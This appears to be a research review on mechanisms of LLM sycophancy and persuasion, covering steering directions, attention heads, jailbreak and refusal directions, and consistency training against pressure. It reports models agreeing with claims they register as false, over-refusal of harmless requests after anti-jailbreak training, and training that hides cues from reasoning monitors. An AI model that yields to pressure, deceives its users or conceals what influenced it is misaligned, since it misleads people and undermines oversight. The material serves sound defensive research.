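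In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues had models debate questions about a text that the judge couldn't read. Model judges reached 76% accuracy, compared with 48% without any help, and human judges reached 88%, compared with 60%. Making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate. The debaters could support their claims with quotations that a program had checked against the text, so persuasion depended partly on finding real evidence. That advantage disappears when a debater can invent a statistic that nobody checks.

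The workshop paper *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* points out that such experiments treat defending a wrong answer as lying, although a speaker lies only if they believe the claim is false. It therefore used subjective questions and measured the debaters' opinions first. Debaters were more persuasive when they argued for what they already believed. This would help a judge only when those beliefs were true.

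Models respond differently to an argument when they are asked to judge it than when a user challenges them with it. Kim and Khashabi also showed their eight models both sides of each disagreement at once and asked for the more accurate answer. The models chose the challenger's answer 43.6% of the time, compared with 56.1% when a user made the same argument in conversation. As judges, they abandoned fewer right answers (31% compared with 45%) but also corrected fewer wrong ones (56% compared with 66%). On balance, judging led to more accurate answers, whether measured in percentage points or odds. GPT-4o mini was an exception and switched more often as a judge.

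Since the reasoning was the same in both settings, part of its effect in conversation must have come from the setting. A user who objects is also implicitly asking the model to reconsider, and the model may defer to that request even when the objection itself is weak.

Social cues can still influence models when they are judging arguments. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026) reports that naming a source changes how models rate an argument, and that the change depends on what the argument says, so a fixed preference for some sources can't explain it. The models seem to react to whether the argument fits the source. For example, a case for nuclear power may get a different score when it is attributed to a group the model expects to oppose it. In the models' explanations, doubts about whether the source would say such a thing affected the score for the argument's strength. The source affected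 how the models evaluated the argument itself, much as an attractive speaker can change how a person thinks about a message. Hiding the debaters' names from a judge would remove this influence, but also information about whom to trust.

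## Do different ways of giving in share an internal mechanism?

Different ways of giving in probably share part of an internal mechanism. In small open models, several kinds of appeal turn right answers into wrong ones through the same few components. But those components are also involved when a model changes its answer because of good evidence, so the tactics may share only the ordinary process by which a model picks an answer. There is less evidence for a single internal weakness that every tactic exploits.

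Some experiments test whether different tactics cause the same failure through the same internal mechanism, for example whether flattery and a fake citation get a model to accept the same wrong date in the same way. Only these experiments bear directly on whether susceptibility is general. Much of the research instead tests whether different failures, such as accepting a wrong date and praising the user excessively, have a common source. That is a separate question, because a model could have different processes for agreeing and for praising even if every tactic acted on its agreement through a single process.

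### Pressure from one user and from a group

Zhang and Chen compared two tactics that push a model towards the same kind of wrong answer: a single user claiming authority, and three agents agreeing on something false. Across 15 models, those that gave in more often to the user also tended to give in more often to the group (R² = 0.31, a correlation of about 0.56). Zhang and Chen conclude that a model vulnerable to one of these pressures is "inherently vulnerable to the other".

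The correlation supports a weaker claim, that some models may give in more easily than others whatever the tactic. It leaves more than two thirds of the variation in yielding to the group unexplained, and with only 15 models the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.06 to 0.83. Differences in truth margins could also produce it, because a model that is less sure of its answers will give in more easily to anyone. Still, this is one of the few studies that compare the same models under two tactics.

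Zhang and Chen then reduced the activations of three small models to two dimensions and plotted them. Pressure from the user and pressure from the group both moved the points away from the neutral ones, in directions at an acute angle to each other. They call this shared region a "compliance subspace". But an acute angle can be anything below 90 degrees, and Zhang and Chen judge the angles from the plots without giving their size. In one of the three models, InternLM3-8B, user pressure moved the points mainly along one axis of the plot and group pressure mainly along the other, which looks more like two directions than one.

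Even a small angle wouldn't show that yielding to the user and yielding to the group have the same cause. Both kinds of pressure add a claim to the neutral prompt, and the activations will reflect that extra text whether or not the model gives in. To show that the shared part of the activations causes the yielding, Zhang and Chen would have had to remove it and check that the model then resisted both the user and the group.

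The group's influence may not be social either. In an experiment in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026), a model changed its answer 91.6% of the time when the prompt contained a wrong answer with no speaker, and 51.3% of the time when one named speaker gave it. So a user and a group could shift activations in similar directions just because both mention the wrong answer.

### A rule that is almost true by definition

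Zhang and Chen also propose that a model gives in when a social signal exceeds its knowledge. They define both quantities from the raw scores, $L$, that the model gives to the true and false answers before it converts them to probabilities:

$$\text{social} = L_{\text{pressure}}(\text{false}) - L_{\text{neutral}}(\text{false}),$$

$$\text{knowledge} = L_{\text{neutral}}(\text{true}) - L_{\text{neutral}}(\text{false}).$$

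The neutral score of the false answer appears in both definitions and cancels, so the social signal exceeds knowledge exactly when

$$L_{\text{pressure}}(\text{false}) > L_{\text{neutral}}(\text{true}).$$

A model that has to choose between the two answers picks the false one when $L_{\text{pressure}}(\text{false}) > L_{\text{pressure}}(\text{true})$. The rule differs from this condition only in using the true answer's score from before the pressure. If pressure doesn't change that score, the rule just restates the outcome. The high accuracy of Zhang and Chen's fitted boundary is therefore weak evidence that two internal signals compete.

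The fitted boundaries also show where the rule fails. For InternLM3-8B, the boundary is

$$\text{social} = 0.87 \times \text{knowledge} - 7.0.$$

The large negative constant seems to mean that even weak social signals can make the model give in, whereas Zhang and Chen interpret it as a "safety zone" in which weak signals have no effect. With knowledge at 7, the boundary is at about −0.9, so the model can give in even if pressure slightly lowers the false answer's score. In that case, the pressure must also have lowered the true answer's score, which the social signal doesn't measure. Raw scores can also all rise or fall together without changing any probability, and the formula would count that shift as social pressure.

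### A direction can fit by accident

A more careful search found almost no sign of a shared direction. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) asked two models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters trivia questions, then challenged their answers with bare doubt, a claim of expertise, an expression of hurt feelings, or a report that everyone else disagreed. They then looked for a direction that separated cases where a model was about to give in from cases where it was about to hold firm, regardless of the challenge.

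They scored each direction by how often it ranked a random case of yielding above a random case of holding firm, so guessing scores 0.5. An early version, built from 52 cases in Qwen2.5-1.5B, scored 0.81 on those same cases but only 0.53 on questions not used to build it. With 1,536 dimensions and only 52 cases, some direction will separate almost any two groups, including groups chosen at random.

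With more data, the best scores on new questions were 0.58 for Qwen and 0.55 for Llama-3.2-1B, well below the 0.70 Aamir and Bin Adil had set in advance as the minimum for a usable direction. The method itself worked, since it found a direction that perfectly distinguished prompts with a challenge from prompts without one.

Aamir and Bin Adil also found similar directions when they compared each of the four challenges with an unchallenged prompt, with cosine similarities of 0.64 to 0.88. These directions track whether the prompt contains a challenge, not whether the model gives in, and they attribute much of the similarity to the length and format of the prompts. The similar shifts that Zhang and Chen plotted could have the same explanation.

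The two models differed in which challenge worked best. Qwen switched to a wrong answer in 50% of cases after bare doubt and 38% after hurt feelings, while Llama did so in 38% and 52%. Both differences were statistically significant, but the reversal depends partly on scoring, because Llama often responded to bare doubt by dropping its answer without choosing another. If dropping an answer counts as yielding, Llama's rates become 52% and 60%, and the gap between them shrinks from about 15 points to 7.

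A failed search for one direction in two very small models doesn't rule out a shared mechanism. Aamir and Bin Adil looked only at the overall activations just before the reply, and the relevant signal may be easier to find in particular components. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) found that steering worked best in a small set of middle-layer attention heads, which move information between parts of the text. These heads attended unusually strongly to the user's expressions of doubt.

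### Three kinds of appeal, one group of heads

Work on attention heads has produced the best evidence so far that different tactics share an internal mechanism. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (Sun, Kong and colleagues, 2026) tested four open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. Each question came with nine appeals for a particular wrong answer, three based on logic, three on credibility and three on emotion. The models gave up 34 to 63% of their correct answers.

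Sun and colleagues used activation patching to find out which components mattered. They ran a model on a neutral prompt and on a persuasive one, then repeated the persuasive run with a single head's output replaced by its output from the neutral run. If the correct answer became much more likely, that head had carried some of the persuasion's effect.

One or two heads in each model made a large difference, while most made almost none. The first column of figures below shows how many percentage points the correct answer's probability rose. The second comes from a further test in which the model had good reason to change its answer.

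| Model | Rise after restoring the head | Head's rank when evidence justified the change |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 47 | 1st of 1,024 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66 | 1st of 768 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 36 | 2nd of 1,024 |
| Qwen3 4B, first head | 36 | 3rd of 1,152 |
| Qwen3 4B, second head | 28 | 1st of 1,152 |

These heads attend to one of the answer options and copy its identity forward, doing little reasoning themselves. The model then gives that option. Persuasive text changes which option the heads attend to. In Llama, restoring only the head's attention pattern accounted for 42 of the 47 points. Sun and colleagues traced the change in attention to earlier heads that detect keywords in the appeal and mark the corresponding option. They could steer the model towards any of the four options by adjusting that mark directly.

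The mechanism doesn't depend on the appeal naming the wrong answer. When Sun and colleagues replaced the names with descriptions, such as "the Father of History" for Herodotus, the models gave up 21 to 39% of their correct answers, and the same heads still mattered most.

All this fits a general susceptibility, but the second column of the table suggests a less worrying interpretation, because the same heads also affect the answer when new information justifies changing it. In that test, the model first read an ambiguous passage and correctly answered that it couldn't tell. A longer version of the passage then settled the question. When Sun and colleagues copied the output of one head from the longer version into the shorter one, the heads from the persuasion experiment again ranked at or near the top. In Llama, Gemma and OLMo, copying just one of them changed 40 to 47% of the answers. In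 Qwen it changed at most 6%.

The heads therefore seem to be part of how a model chooses an option from a list. Any successful persuasion has to affect that choice, just as a bribe and an honest argument can each change a verdict only by changing the judge's decision. Different tactics could share this last step and still exploit quite separate weaknesses earlier on.

The published rankings also average over the three kinds of appeal, so a head that matters only for emotional appeals could be missed. Every persuasive prompt ended with the same sentence saying that the model would surely agree, and some of the shared effect may come from that sentence.

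Tactics may well use separate signals earlier in the process. In the experiment by Kumar and Chopra described above, removing a direction for a "verified source" protected models much better against the source than against a user who claimed expertise. Separate signals for each tactic, followed by a shared step for choosing an answer, would explain both results, though nobody seems to have traced the signals and the shared step in one model.

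Sun and colleagues also tried to defend models against persuasion by targeting the shared step. They trained a small correction to the important heads, which raised accuracy under persuasion by 12 to 41 points and preserved about 95% of the models' correct answers to neutral prompts. But the same heads also respond to good evidence, and neutral prompts don't test whether the corrected model still accepts a valid argument.

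### Jailbreaks and the decision to refuse

The evidence for a shared mechanism is older and seems stronger for refusals. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2024) tested 25 types of jailbreak on four chat models that are now several generations old. For each effective type, it averaged the difference in activations between the same harmful requests with and without the jailbreak. The resulting directions mostly had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 with one another. This is a substantial overlap, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would have a similarity close to zero. The directions are still far from identical, since a similarity of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees.

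Ball and colleagues then subtracted each type's direction while the models processed jailbreaks that had previously worked. Subtracting any one of these directions reduced the average success rate to 14% or less, even though most of the test jailbreaks were of other types. Subtracting a random direction of the same length left 57 to 71% successful, and part of that drop came from garbled replies. Unlike comparing angles, this experiment tested causation, and the protection carried over between jailbreaks as different as fictional stories and strings of machine-generated nonsense.

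The result may reflect how refusal works more than how the jailbreaks work. The models usually refused the plain requests and granted the jailbroken ones, so each direction partly captured the difference between refusing and complying. Subtracting it would push a model back towards refusal however the jailbreak had worked. Also, few of the 25 jailbreak types were persuasion tactics such as flattery or appeals to authority.

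Ball and colleagues tested a more specific common cause, that jailbreaks succeed by making the model represent a request as less harmful. In most of the models, effective jailbreaks weakened the activation pattern associated with harmful requests. But how much a jailbreak weakened this pattern was not clearly related to how often the jailbreak worked.

Other research has examined whether refusal itself depends on one direction. Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that a single direction strongly influenced refusal, and that adding it made models refuse harmless requests, according to *Minionese* (2026). But *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found families of directions that strengthened refusal in every model tested, with up to five independent directions in a family. *Minionese* also describes experiments from 2025 which found that recognising harm is separate from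 refusing, so a jailbroken model can still represent a request as harmful while complying with it.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) studied 11 categories of refusal, including refusals of requests that were dangerous, impossible for the model to carry out, or too vague to answer. The directions for these categories typically had similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, about the same as Ball and colleagues' jailbreak directions, and some pairs were almost at right angles. Yet adding any of them had nearly the same effect, making the model refuse almost everything. The refusals differed in style. For instance, one direction produced legal disclaimers and another terse statements of confusion.

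Steering of this kind is a poor defence. Joad and colleagues used a test set on which the unsteered models refused half of the requests they should refuse and half of those they should grant. Strong steering made Gemma 2 9B refuse at least 92% of both kinds, so its overall accuracy stayed at around 50%.

The experiment also shows a limit of steering. Directions that differ a good deal can have the same effect because they all push on one final decision. When Joad and colleagues broke the activations down into finer features, they found a core shared by many categories and many other features specific to one or a few. Removing a single category's direction often left most other refusals in place, while removing a direction built from all 11 categories affected most of them. Refusal thus appears to have a common component and several specialised ones, and a test that only adds directions detects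 only the common one.

### Steering may not follow the model's own route

Steering a model along a direction can change its behaviour even if that direction isn't what normally produces the behaviour. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026), in *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, tested whether it is for refusal and sycophancy in Qwen2.5-7B. They found that the refusal direction does normally produce most of the model's refusal behaviour. When they disabled the connections that build up this direction, the model's tendency to refuse fell sharply, and restoring the activations along that direction alone recovered 94% of the loss.

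The results for sycophancy were less clear-cut. They compared how the model behaved when instructed to be sycophantic and when instructed not to be. Steering with one direction, taken from the model's replies, clearly reduced sycophancy. But changing only the activations' component along that direction to match the non-sycophantic case accounted for less than a third of the difference in behaviour between the two instructions.

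They also steered with two sycophancy directions on the same 300 questions. A direction taken from the end of the prompt closed 54.5% of the gap between sycophantic and non-sycophantic behaviour, and one taken from the replies closed 21.0%. Using both closed 74.9%, almost exactly the sum of the two, as would be expected if they captured different parts of the behaviour.

If refusal depends largely on one direction in the model's activations, many jailbreaks could seem alike because they all defeat the same safeguard. Sycophancy has no equally compact safeguard in this model, so shared effects among jailbreaks are not a reason to expect shared effects among tactics that get a model to agree.

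### Agreement and praise come apart

Research on sycophancy mostly compares different failures and has found clear separations between them. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three behaviours: sycophantic agreement, where the model repeats a user's false claim although it can give the right answer; genuine agreement, where it repeats a true claim; and sycophantic praise, where it flatters the user, whether or not it agrees with the claim. The researchers used arithmetic problems and simple facts so that they could vary each behaviour independently, and computed a direction in the model's activations for each.

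In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. They began to separate around layer 10 and were nearly at right angles by layer 25, with a similarity of about 0.07. From layer 30 on, they partly converged again. The direction for praise had a similarity below 0.2 with both throughout. The same pattern appeared in four other models, the largest with 70 billion parameters.

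The early layers apparently represent only that the model is agreeing with the user, while later layers distinguish agreeing with a true claim from agreeing with a false one. This is a little surprising, because in both cases the model's output repeats what the user said.

Steering confirmed the separation. On average across the layers of Qwen3-30B, adding the direction for sycophantic agreement changed the rate of that behaviour by 16.6 percentage points and neither of the others by more than about 1 point. The behaviours were less separate in Llama 3.1 8B, where steering praise changed its rate by 38.8 points but also changed another behaviour's by 7.9. On a harder test built around common misconceptions, the direction for sycophantic agreement still changed its target about 4.5 times as much as the other behaviours.

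The split between the two kinds of agreement may have as much to do with truth as with sycophancy, because they differ only in whether the claim is correct. A direction that tracks false statements in general could produce much the same results. Vennemeyer and colleagues do not settle how sycophantic agreement relates to honesty and deception. The separation of praise from agreement doesn't have this problem, and it is good evidence that a model can flatter and agree through different mechanisms. This fits the finding that people who rate chatbots can tell flattery from agreement.

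It is only weak evidence about tactics, though, because the praise here comes from the model, not the user. A user who flatters a model into accepting a wrong answer is seeking agreement, and could be exploiting the same process as a user who cites an expert.

Earlier researchers had steered "sycophancy" as a single trait, apparently with success. Vennemeyer and colleagues explain that a direction built from mixed examples overlaps with the direction for each behaviour in the mixture. Suppose agreement and praise have directions of equal length at right angles. Their average has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each, so adding it strengthens both behaviours, even though their directions don't overlap. A direction that works on many tactics could likewise be an average of the directions for several separate weaknesses.

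### Facts and opinions, in two models

The internal representations of the same two failures can be close together in one model and far apart in another. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, compared factual sycophancy, where a model first corrects a false claim and then accepts it, with opinion sycophancy, where it starts out neutral and then endorses the user's view. In both cases, they drew the user's pushback at random from the same ten phrases, so the tactic was constant and only the kind of concession varied. A test of general susceptibility would need to vary the tactic and keep the kind of concession constant.

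The researchers built a steering direction for each kind of sycophancy. They also trained a probe for each, a simple classifier that uses the model's activations to predict whether a reply is sycophantic. A probe score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity of the two directions | 0.84 | −0.11 |
| Factual probe, tested on facts | 0.98 | 0.91 |
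| Factual probe, tested on opinions | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Opinion probe, tested on opinions | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Opinion probe, tested on facts | 0.87 | 0.70 |

In Gemma, factual and opinion sycophancy are nearly the same internally. A probe trained on one detects the other almost as well, and steering with either direction works about equally well on both. In Llama, a probe trained on factual sycophancy does only slightly better than chance at detecting opinion sycophancy. Steering with the opinion direction changed the rate of opinion sycophancy by 59 points, while steering with the factual direction changed it by 19. The factual direction changed the rate of factual sycophancy by 22 points, and the opinion direction changed it by 11.

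The steering results are a reason not to rely on angles alone. A similarity of −0.11 suggests that the factual direction would barely affect opinions in Llama, yet it moved them by 19 points. Baez and colleagues also warn that their two sets of conversations differed in ways other than fact versus opinion, which may have affected the directions. In Llama, even the factual direction had only a weak effect on factual sycophancy, so a poorly measured direction could explain part of the contrast with Gemma.

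Separating the two kinds of sycophancy helped a little with defence. With one combined direction, the lowest rates Baez and colleagues could reach in Llama while still getting usable replies were 11% for factual sycophancy and 14% for opinion sycophancy. With two separately adjustable directions, the rates were 9% and 7%. Some improvement is unsurprising, because two adjustable settings allow a wider search than one.

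If these differences hold up, whether different kinds of concession share a mechanism depends on the model. Models from two developers could behave equally sycophantically, yet a fix for one kind of concession could carry over to the other kind in only one of the models.

### Shared components, different directions

Other researchers have found more in common between different failures. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) reports that in each of 12 open models from five developers, the same small set of attention heads contributed to sycophancy about facts, lying about facts and lying on instruction. The models registered that the user's claim was false but agreed with it anyway. Sycophantic behaviour fell roughly tenfold with later training between Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B, but the heads remained and had more causal influence than before.

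This is consistent with the separations above, because one head can write several directions into the activations. Genadi and colleagues, for example, found only limited overlap between their sycophancy direction and directions that earlier work had linked to truthfulness. Two failures can therefore depend on the same heads while a developer can still steer them separately. A claim that two failures "share a mechanism" should specify whether they share heads or directions.

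Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2025), in *Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits*, suggest that sycophancy is a mixture of traits from HEXACO, a model of human personality with six dimensions, including agreeableness, extraversion and honesty-humility. An AI model might agree because it is flexible, sentimental and incurious, or because it is socially confident and immodest. The situation would determine which traits become active, so an emotional appeal and an appeal to status could produce agreement through different mixtures.

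The idea that different ways of giving in share an internal mechanism is so far mostly a hypothesis. Jain and colleagues compared directions for sycophancy and personality traits in four models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, and found that sycophancy aligned best with extraversion. It also aligned noticeably with honesty-humility, which is odd because people who score low on that trait are the ones who flatter others to get what they want. They suggest that modesty, one part of the trait, may explain this. They planned to use steering to test whether adding or subtracting traits produces or reduces sycophancy, but they report only the angles between directions.

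### The missing experiment

No study yet seems to combine many tactics, a single outcome and a causal intervention on each tactic in a current large model. Sun and colleagues came closest, but they tested only three kinds of appeal, in models of at most 12 billion parameters. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) hints that a fuller experiment could find differences between tactics. It compared cases where a model's moral reasoning was stable with cases where it wasn't. Susceptibility differed between them by a factor of 2.00 for arguments about consequences, 1.21 for emotional manipulation and 1.05 for appeals to authority. Unstable reasoning thus seems to matter for arguments about consequences and hardly at all for appeals to authority, but this is a difference in behaviour that could have several internal causes.

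Most of what this experiment needs already exists. An experimenter could take the prompts from Yang and colleagues' 13 conditions, described earlier, which differed only in the user's opening phrase. The openings included appeals to popularity, a false choice between two options, and an invented history of earlier agreement.

*How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026) provides a template for the intervention with one tactic, authority. It isolated a direction for authority by comparing claims from high and low authorities in prompts where the claim was true, so that the direction wouldn't simply track whether the model was being misled. It then added the direction to prompts where the claim conflicted with what the model knew, and compared the effect with that of a random direction of the same length. The same procedure could produce a direction for flattery, popularity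 or emotional appeals, provided that the experimenter tests each one on questions that weren't used to build it.

The crucial step is to remove each tactic's direction in turn and test the model on every other tactic. The invented figures below show what might happen after removing only the authority direction.

| | Yields to authority | Yields to flattery | Accepts valid corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
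| Nothing removed | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| If the tactics share a weakness | 20% | 22% | 78% |
| If the weaknesses are separate | 20% | 49% | 79% |
| If the tactics share only the choice of answer | 20% | 22% | 35% |

The column for valid corrections is needed to distinguish a shared weakness from a general loss of the ability to change an answer. The heads that Sun and colleagues found make such a general loss a serious possibility.

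The experimenter would have to replace the openings that Yang and colleagues used, because those added nothing to the effect of plain repetition and so left no extra effect for an intervention to remove. The new tactics would have to work clearly better than a bare assertion on the model being tested, and such tactics are getting harder to find as newer models give in less. Recent models also often reason in writing before they answer, so a tactic might take effect through a sentence in that reasoning and not through the activations just before the reply. Because the method requires access to a model's activations, only the developers can run it on closed models.

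A partial answer could come much sooner, because Sun and colleagues' appeals are already labeled for logic, credibility and emotion. Ranking the attention heads separately for each would show whether the three kinds of appeal depend on the same heads.

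## Does a defence against one tactic protect against the others?

A defence against one tactic usually gives a model some protection against others, but the protection is uneven and hard to predict. In *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) trained a model to ignore a user's suggested answers. This removed about two thirds of the effect of asking "Are you sure?" but only about an eighth of the effect of a bad argument. Occasionally a defence against one failure makes another worse. Few experiments check whether the defended model still accepts a valid correction, so some of the apparent protection could be a general reluctance to change answers.

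### How to test whether protection spreads

As described earlier, a developer can test this by training a model against one tactic, such as flattery, and measuring how often it yields to others. The result needs two comparisons. Further training of any kind can change how often a model yields, so a control copy should get the same amount of training on prompts without pressure. Another copy should train directly on the left-out tactic, to show how much protection was possible. Suppose authority works 45% of the time on the control copy, 30% on the copy trained against flattery, and 15% on the copy trained against authority. Flattery training then gave half the protection that direct training gave:

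$$\frac{45-30}{45-15} = 0.5.$$

This figure should be near 1 if the tactics exploit the same weakness and near 0 if they exploit separate ones. Every copy should also receive valid corrections and harmless requests that look suspicious. None of the experiments below includes all of these checks.

### Training a model to ignore pressure

Many failures occur only when a prompt contains an irrelevant cue, and without the cue the same model answers correctly or refuses. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) use the model's response to the plain prompt as the training target. They pair each clean prompt with a wrapped version that adds a cue, such as a user's preference for a wrong answer or the text of a jailbreak, and use one of two methods to train the model to treat the wrapped prompt like the clean one.

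Output matching, which Chua and colleagues introduced, works on the reply. The model answers the clean prompt, and the developer trains it to give that same answer to the wrapped prompt. Activation matching works on the internal activations while the model reads the prompt. It minimises

$$\big\| h(\text{wrapped}) - h_0(\text{clean}) \big\|^2,$$

averaged over layers and positions, where $h$ stands for the activations of the model in training and $h_0$ for those of the original model. Irpan and colleagues compare only the stretch of text at the end that both prompts share, because matching every position made training unstable. A preliminary experiment suggested that this could work. When they pasted the clean activations into a small model's run on the wrapped prompt, it resisted the wrong suggestion 86% of the time, up from 49%.

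The table gives results for two of the five models. In the two rows on harmless requests, the prompts sound dangerous or resemble a jailbreak.

| | Gemini 2.5 Flash: before | Outputs matched | Activations matched | Gemma 3 27B: before | Outputs matched | Activations matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resists a wrong suggestion | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% |
| Jailbreaks that succeed | 67.8% | 2.9% | 52.2% | 76.4% | 11.0% | 56.3% |
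| Answers harmless requests that sound dangerous | 89.5% | 77.9% | 81.4% | 93.0% | 93.0% | 94.2% |
| Answers harmless requests that resemble jailbreaks | 98.1% | 73.1% | 95.2% | 97.1% | 89.4% | 100.0% |

Output matching almost eliminated the jailbreaks in Gemini, but the model then wrongly refused about a quarter of the harmless requests that resembled them. Activation matching stopped far fewer jailbreaks but caused fewer wrong refusals. The figures for harmless requests are rough, since each test had only about 100 prompts. Irpan and colleagues note that some other training settings gave weaker protection with fewer wrong refusals.

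The researchers trained separate copies of the model for sycophancy and for jailbreaks, and don't report testing either copy on the other failure. The same training method can therefore reduce both failures, but the results don't show whether training against one also reduces the other. The jailbreak tests included attack types missing from the training data, but the published rates combine these with types that were in it.

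### One cue in training, other cues in the test

Chua and colleagues' experiment comes closer to the ideal design. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo, now a very old model, with output matching on prompts in which the user suggested an answer. They picked the suggested answer at random, so it was sometimes right, and the model had no reason to learn to contradict the user. They then tested eight other cues on new tasks. In most rows, the figures show how many percentage points more often the model gave a particular wrong answer when a cue pointed to it. In the rows for "Are you sure?" and option order, the figures show how often the model changed its answer.

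| Cue | Before | Control copy | Trained copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (used in training) | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| "Are you sure?" | 50 | 39 | 17 |
| A worked example with a wrong answer | 36 | 28 | 10 |
| An irrelevant fact about one option | 14 | 12 | 6 |
| A symbol that marks the right answer in earlier examples | 52 | 34 | 21 |
| Bets judged by how they turned out | 34 | 33 | 25 |
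| A wrong answer already in the model's own turn | 33 | 32 | 25 |
| An argument for a wrong answer | 67 | 72 | 59 |
| Order of the options | 51 | 48 | 49 |

On average, the effect of the left-out cues fell by 37% in the trained copy and 12% in the control copy. This 25-point difference is a little under half of the 58-point difference for the cue used in training.

Most of these cues aren't persuasion tactics. The two left-out cues most like persuasion tactics, "Are you sure?" and the argument, gave very different results. Chua and colleagues suggest that an argument leads the model to copy its flawed steps, whereas the other cues fix the model's attention on a particular answer. The protection against "Are you sure?" is a little surprising, because Huang and Zhang found that a model's susceptibility to opinions barely predicted its susceptibility to challenges. Both results could be true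 if the training reduces two weaknesses that otherwise vary independently between models.

Training on more varied prompts gave better protection against cues left out of training. When Chua and colleagues trained on many paraphrases of the suggestion, the effect of those cues fell by 37%. With only one version, it fell by 20%, not much better than the control. So when protection fails to spread to other tactics, narrow training may be the reason, even if the tactics share a weakness.

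Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, trained models to resist arguments for wrong answers, then tested them on five other cues. Training by output matching reduced the average effect of these cues in Llama 3.1 8B but not in GPT-OSS 20B. It made GPT-OSS 20B more likely to defend a wrong answer already present in its own earlier turn, the only cue that involved a conversation of several turns. Whether protection spreads can therefore depend on the model, even when the training and tests are the same.

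In both models, output matching also made the reasoning less likely to mention a cue that had changed the answer, even for cues that weren't in the training. The clean reply never mentions a cue, so copying it teaches the model to leave cues out of its reasoning as well as to resist them. Anyone who monitors the reasoning for signs of manipulation would then miss some cases.

Imran and colleagues' alternative, rate matching, rewards the model only for its final answers. Suppose it picks the suggested answer 40% of the time with the cue and 5% without it. The reward for each reply to the prompt with the cue is

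$$-(0.40-0.05)\,(T-0.40),$$

where $T$ is 1 if the reply follows the cue and 0 if it doesn't. Following the cue earns −0.21 and ignoring it earns +0.14, and both rewards shrink to zero as the two rates converge. This reduced the average effect of the left-out cues in both models, without significantly reducing how often the models mentioned any of those cues. It needed only 64 questions, compared with at least 2,000 for output matching, but the model had to answer each version of each question 128 times.

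### Resisting authority without ignoring evidence

A model trained to ignore everything a user adds would do well on most of these tests. Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, tried to prevent this by giving the model evidence as well as pressure. Each question came with two opposing sets of evidence, and the user claimed one of three levels of authority but always pushed the same opinion. Training rewarded the model for giving the same answer it had given from that evidence without pressure, so the right answer changed when the evidence did.

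The training used only claims of authority, but it also helped against some other kinds of pressure. Five open models accepted a suggested wrong answer 16 to 17 percentage points less often. Yielding to "Are you sure?" fell by zero to four points, but it was already below 7%. The models also gave less excessive emotional validation. They got no better at challenging a user's mistaken framing or at resisting moral sycophancy. Mohsin and colleagues attribute this to the need to question a premise rather than withstand an authority. When a user was emotionally invested in an opinion, the untrained model did very slightly better than the trained one.

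Resistance to pressure and attention to evidence seem to be separately trainable. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average contradiction score between answers based on opposing evidence rose from 0.30 to 0.42, so training hadn't simply made the model rigid. When Mohsin and colleagues removed the reward for resisting pressure, answers drifted about five times as much under pressure, but agreement with the evidence hardly changed. Some of the published figures look wrong, so the smaller effects deserve some caution. For example, the paper gives the contradiction score as −0.78 for one stage of training, but the score is an average of probabilities and can't be negative.

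### From sycophancy to jailbreaks and back

Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, tested whether training against one failure protects against others, which Irpan and colleagues didn't report. They trained copies of Gemma 3 27B against one failure each, then tested every copy on four: sycophancy, jailbreaks, prefill attacks (in which the attacker writes the start of the model's reply), and signs of distress after repeated rejection (which a judge model scored from 0 to 10). Lower is better on all four, and the sycophancy figures are relative to the original model.

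| Trained against | Sycophancy | Jailbreaks that succeed | Distress | Added compliance from prefills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.00 | 49% | 4.50 | 52 points |
| Sycophancy | 0.04 | 47% | 5.91 | 34 points |
| Jailbreaks | 0.42 | 51% | 0.81 | 34 points |
| Distress | 0.94 | 87% | 0.54 | 40 points |

Jailbreak training cut sycophancy by more than half without using any sycophancy prompts, but sycophancy training barely affected jailbreaks. This asymmetry could come from either the failure being trained against or the training method, since jailbreak training used output matching and sycophancy training used a variant of activation matching. Oddly, jailbreak training didn't reduce jailbreaks on this test, so better refusals on it can't explain the drop in sycophancy.

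Training against distress raised jailbreak success from 49% to 87%. Gautam and colleagues think the model learned to stay calm and keep helping under pressure, which is appropriate when a user rejects a correct answer but not when a user wants something dangerous. On this account, protection carries over between situations that call for the same response. Two tactics could therefore exploit the same weakness but need different training, because a developer wants the model to keep helping when faced with one and refuse when faced with the other.

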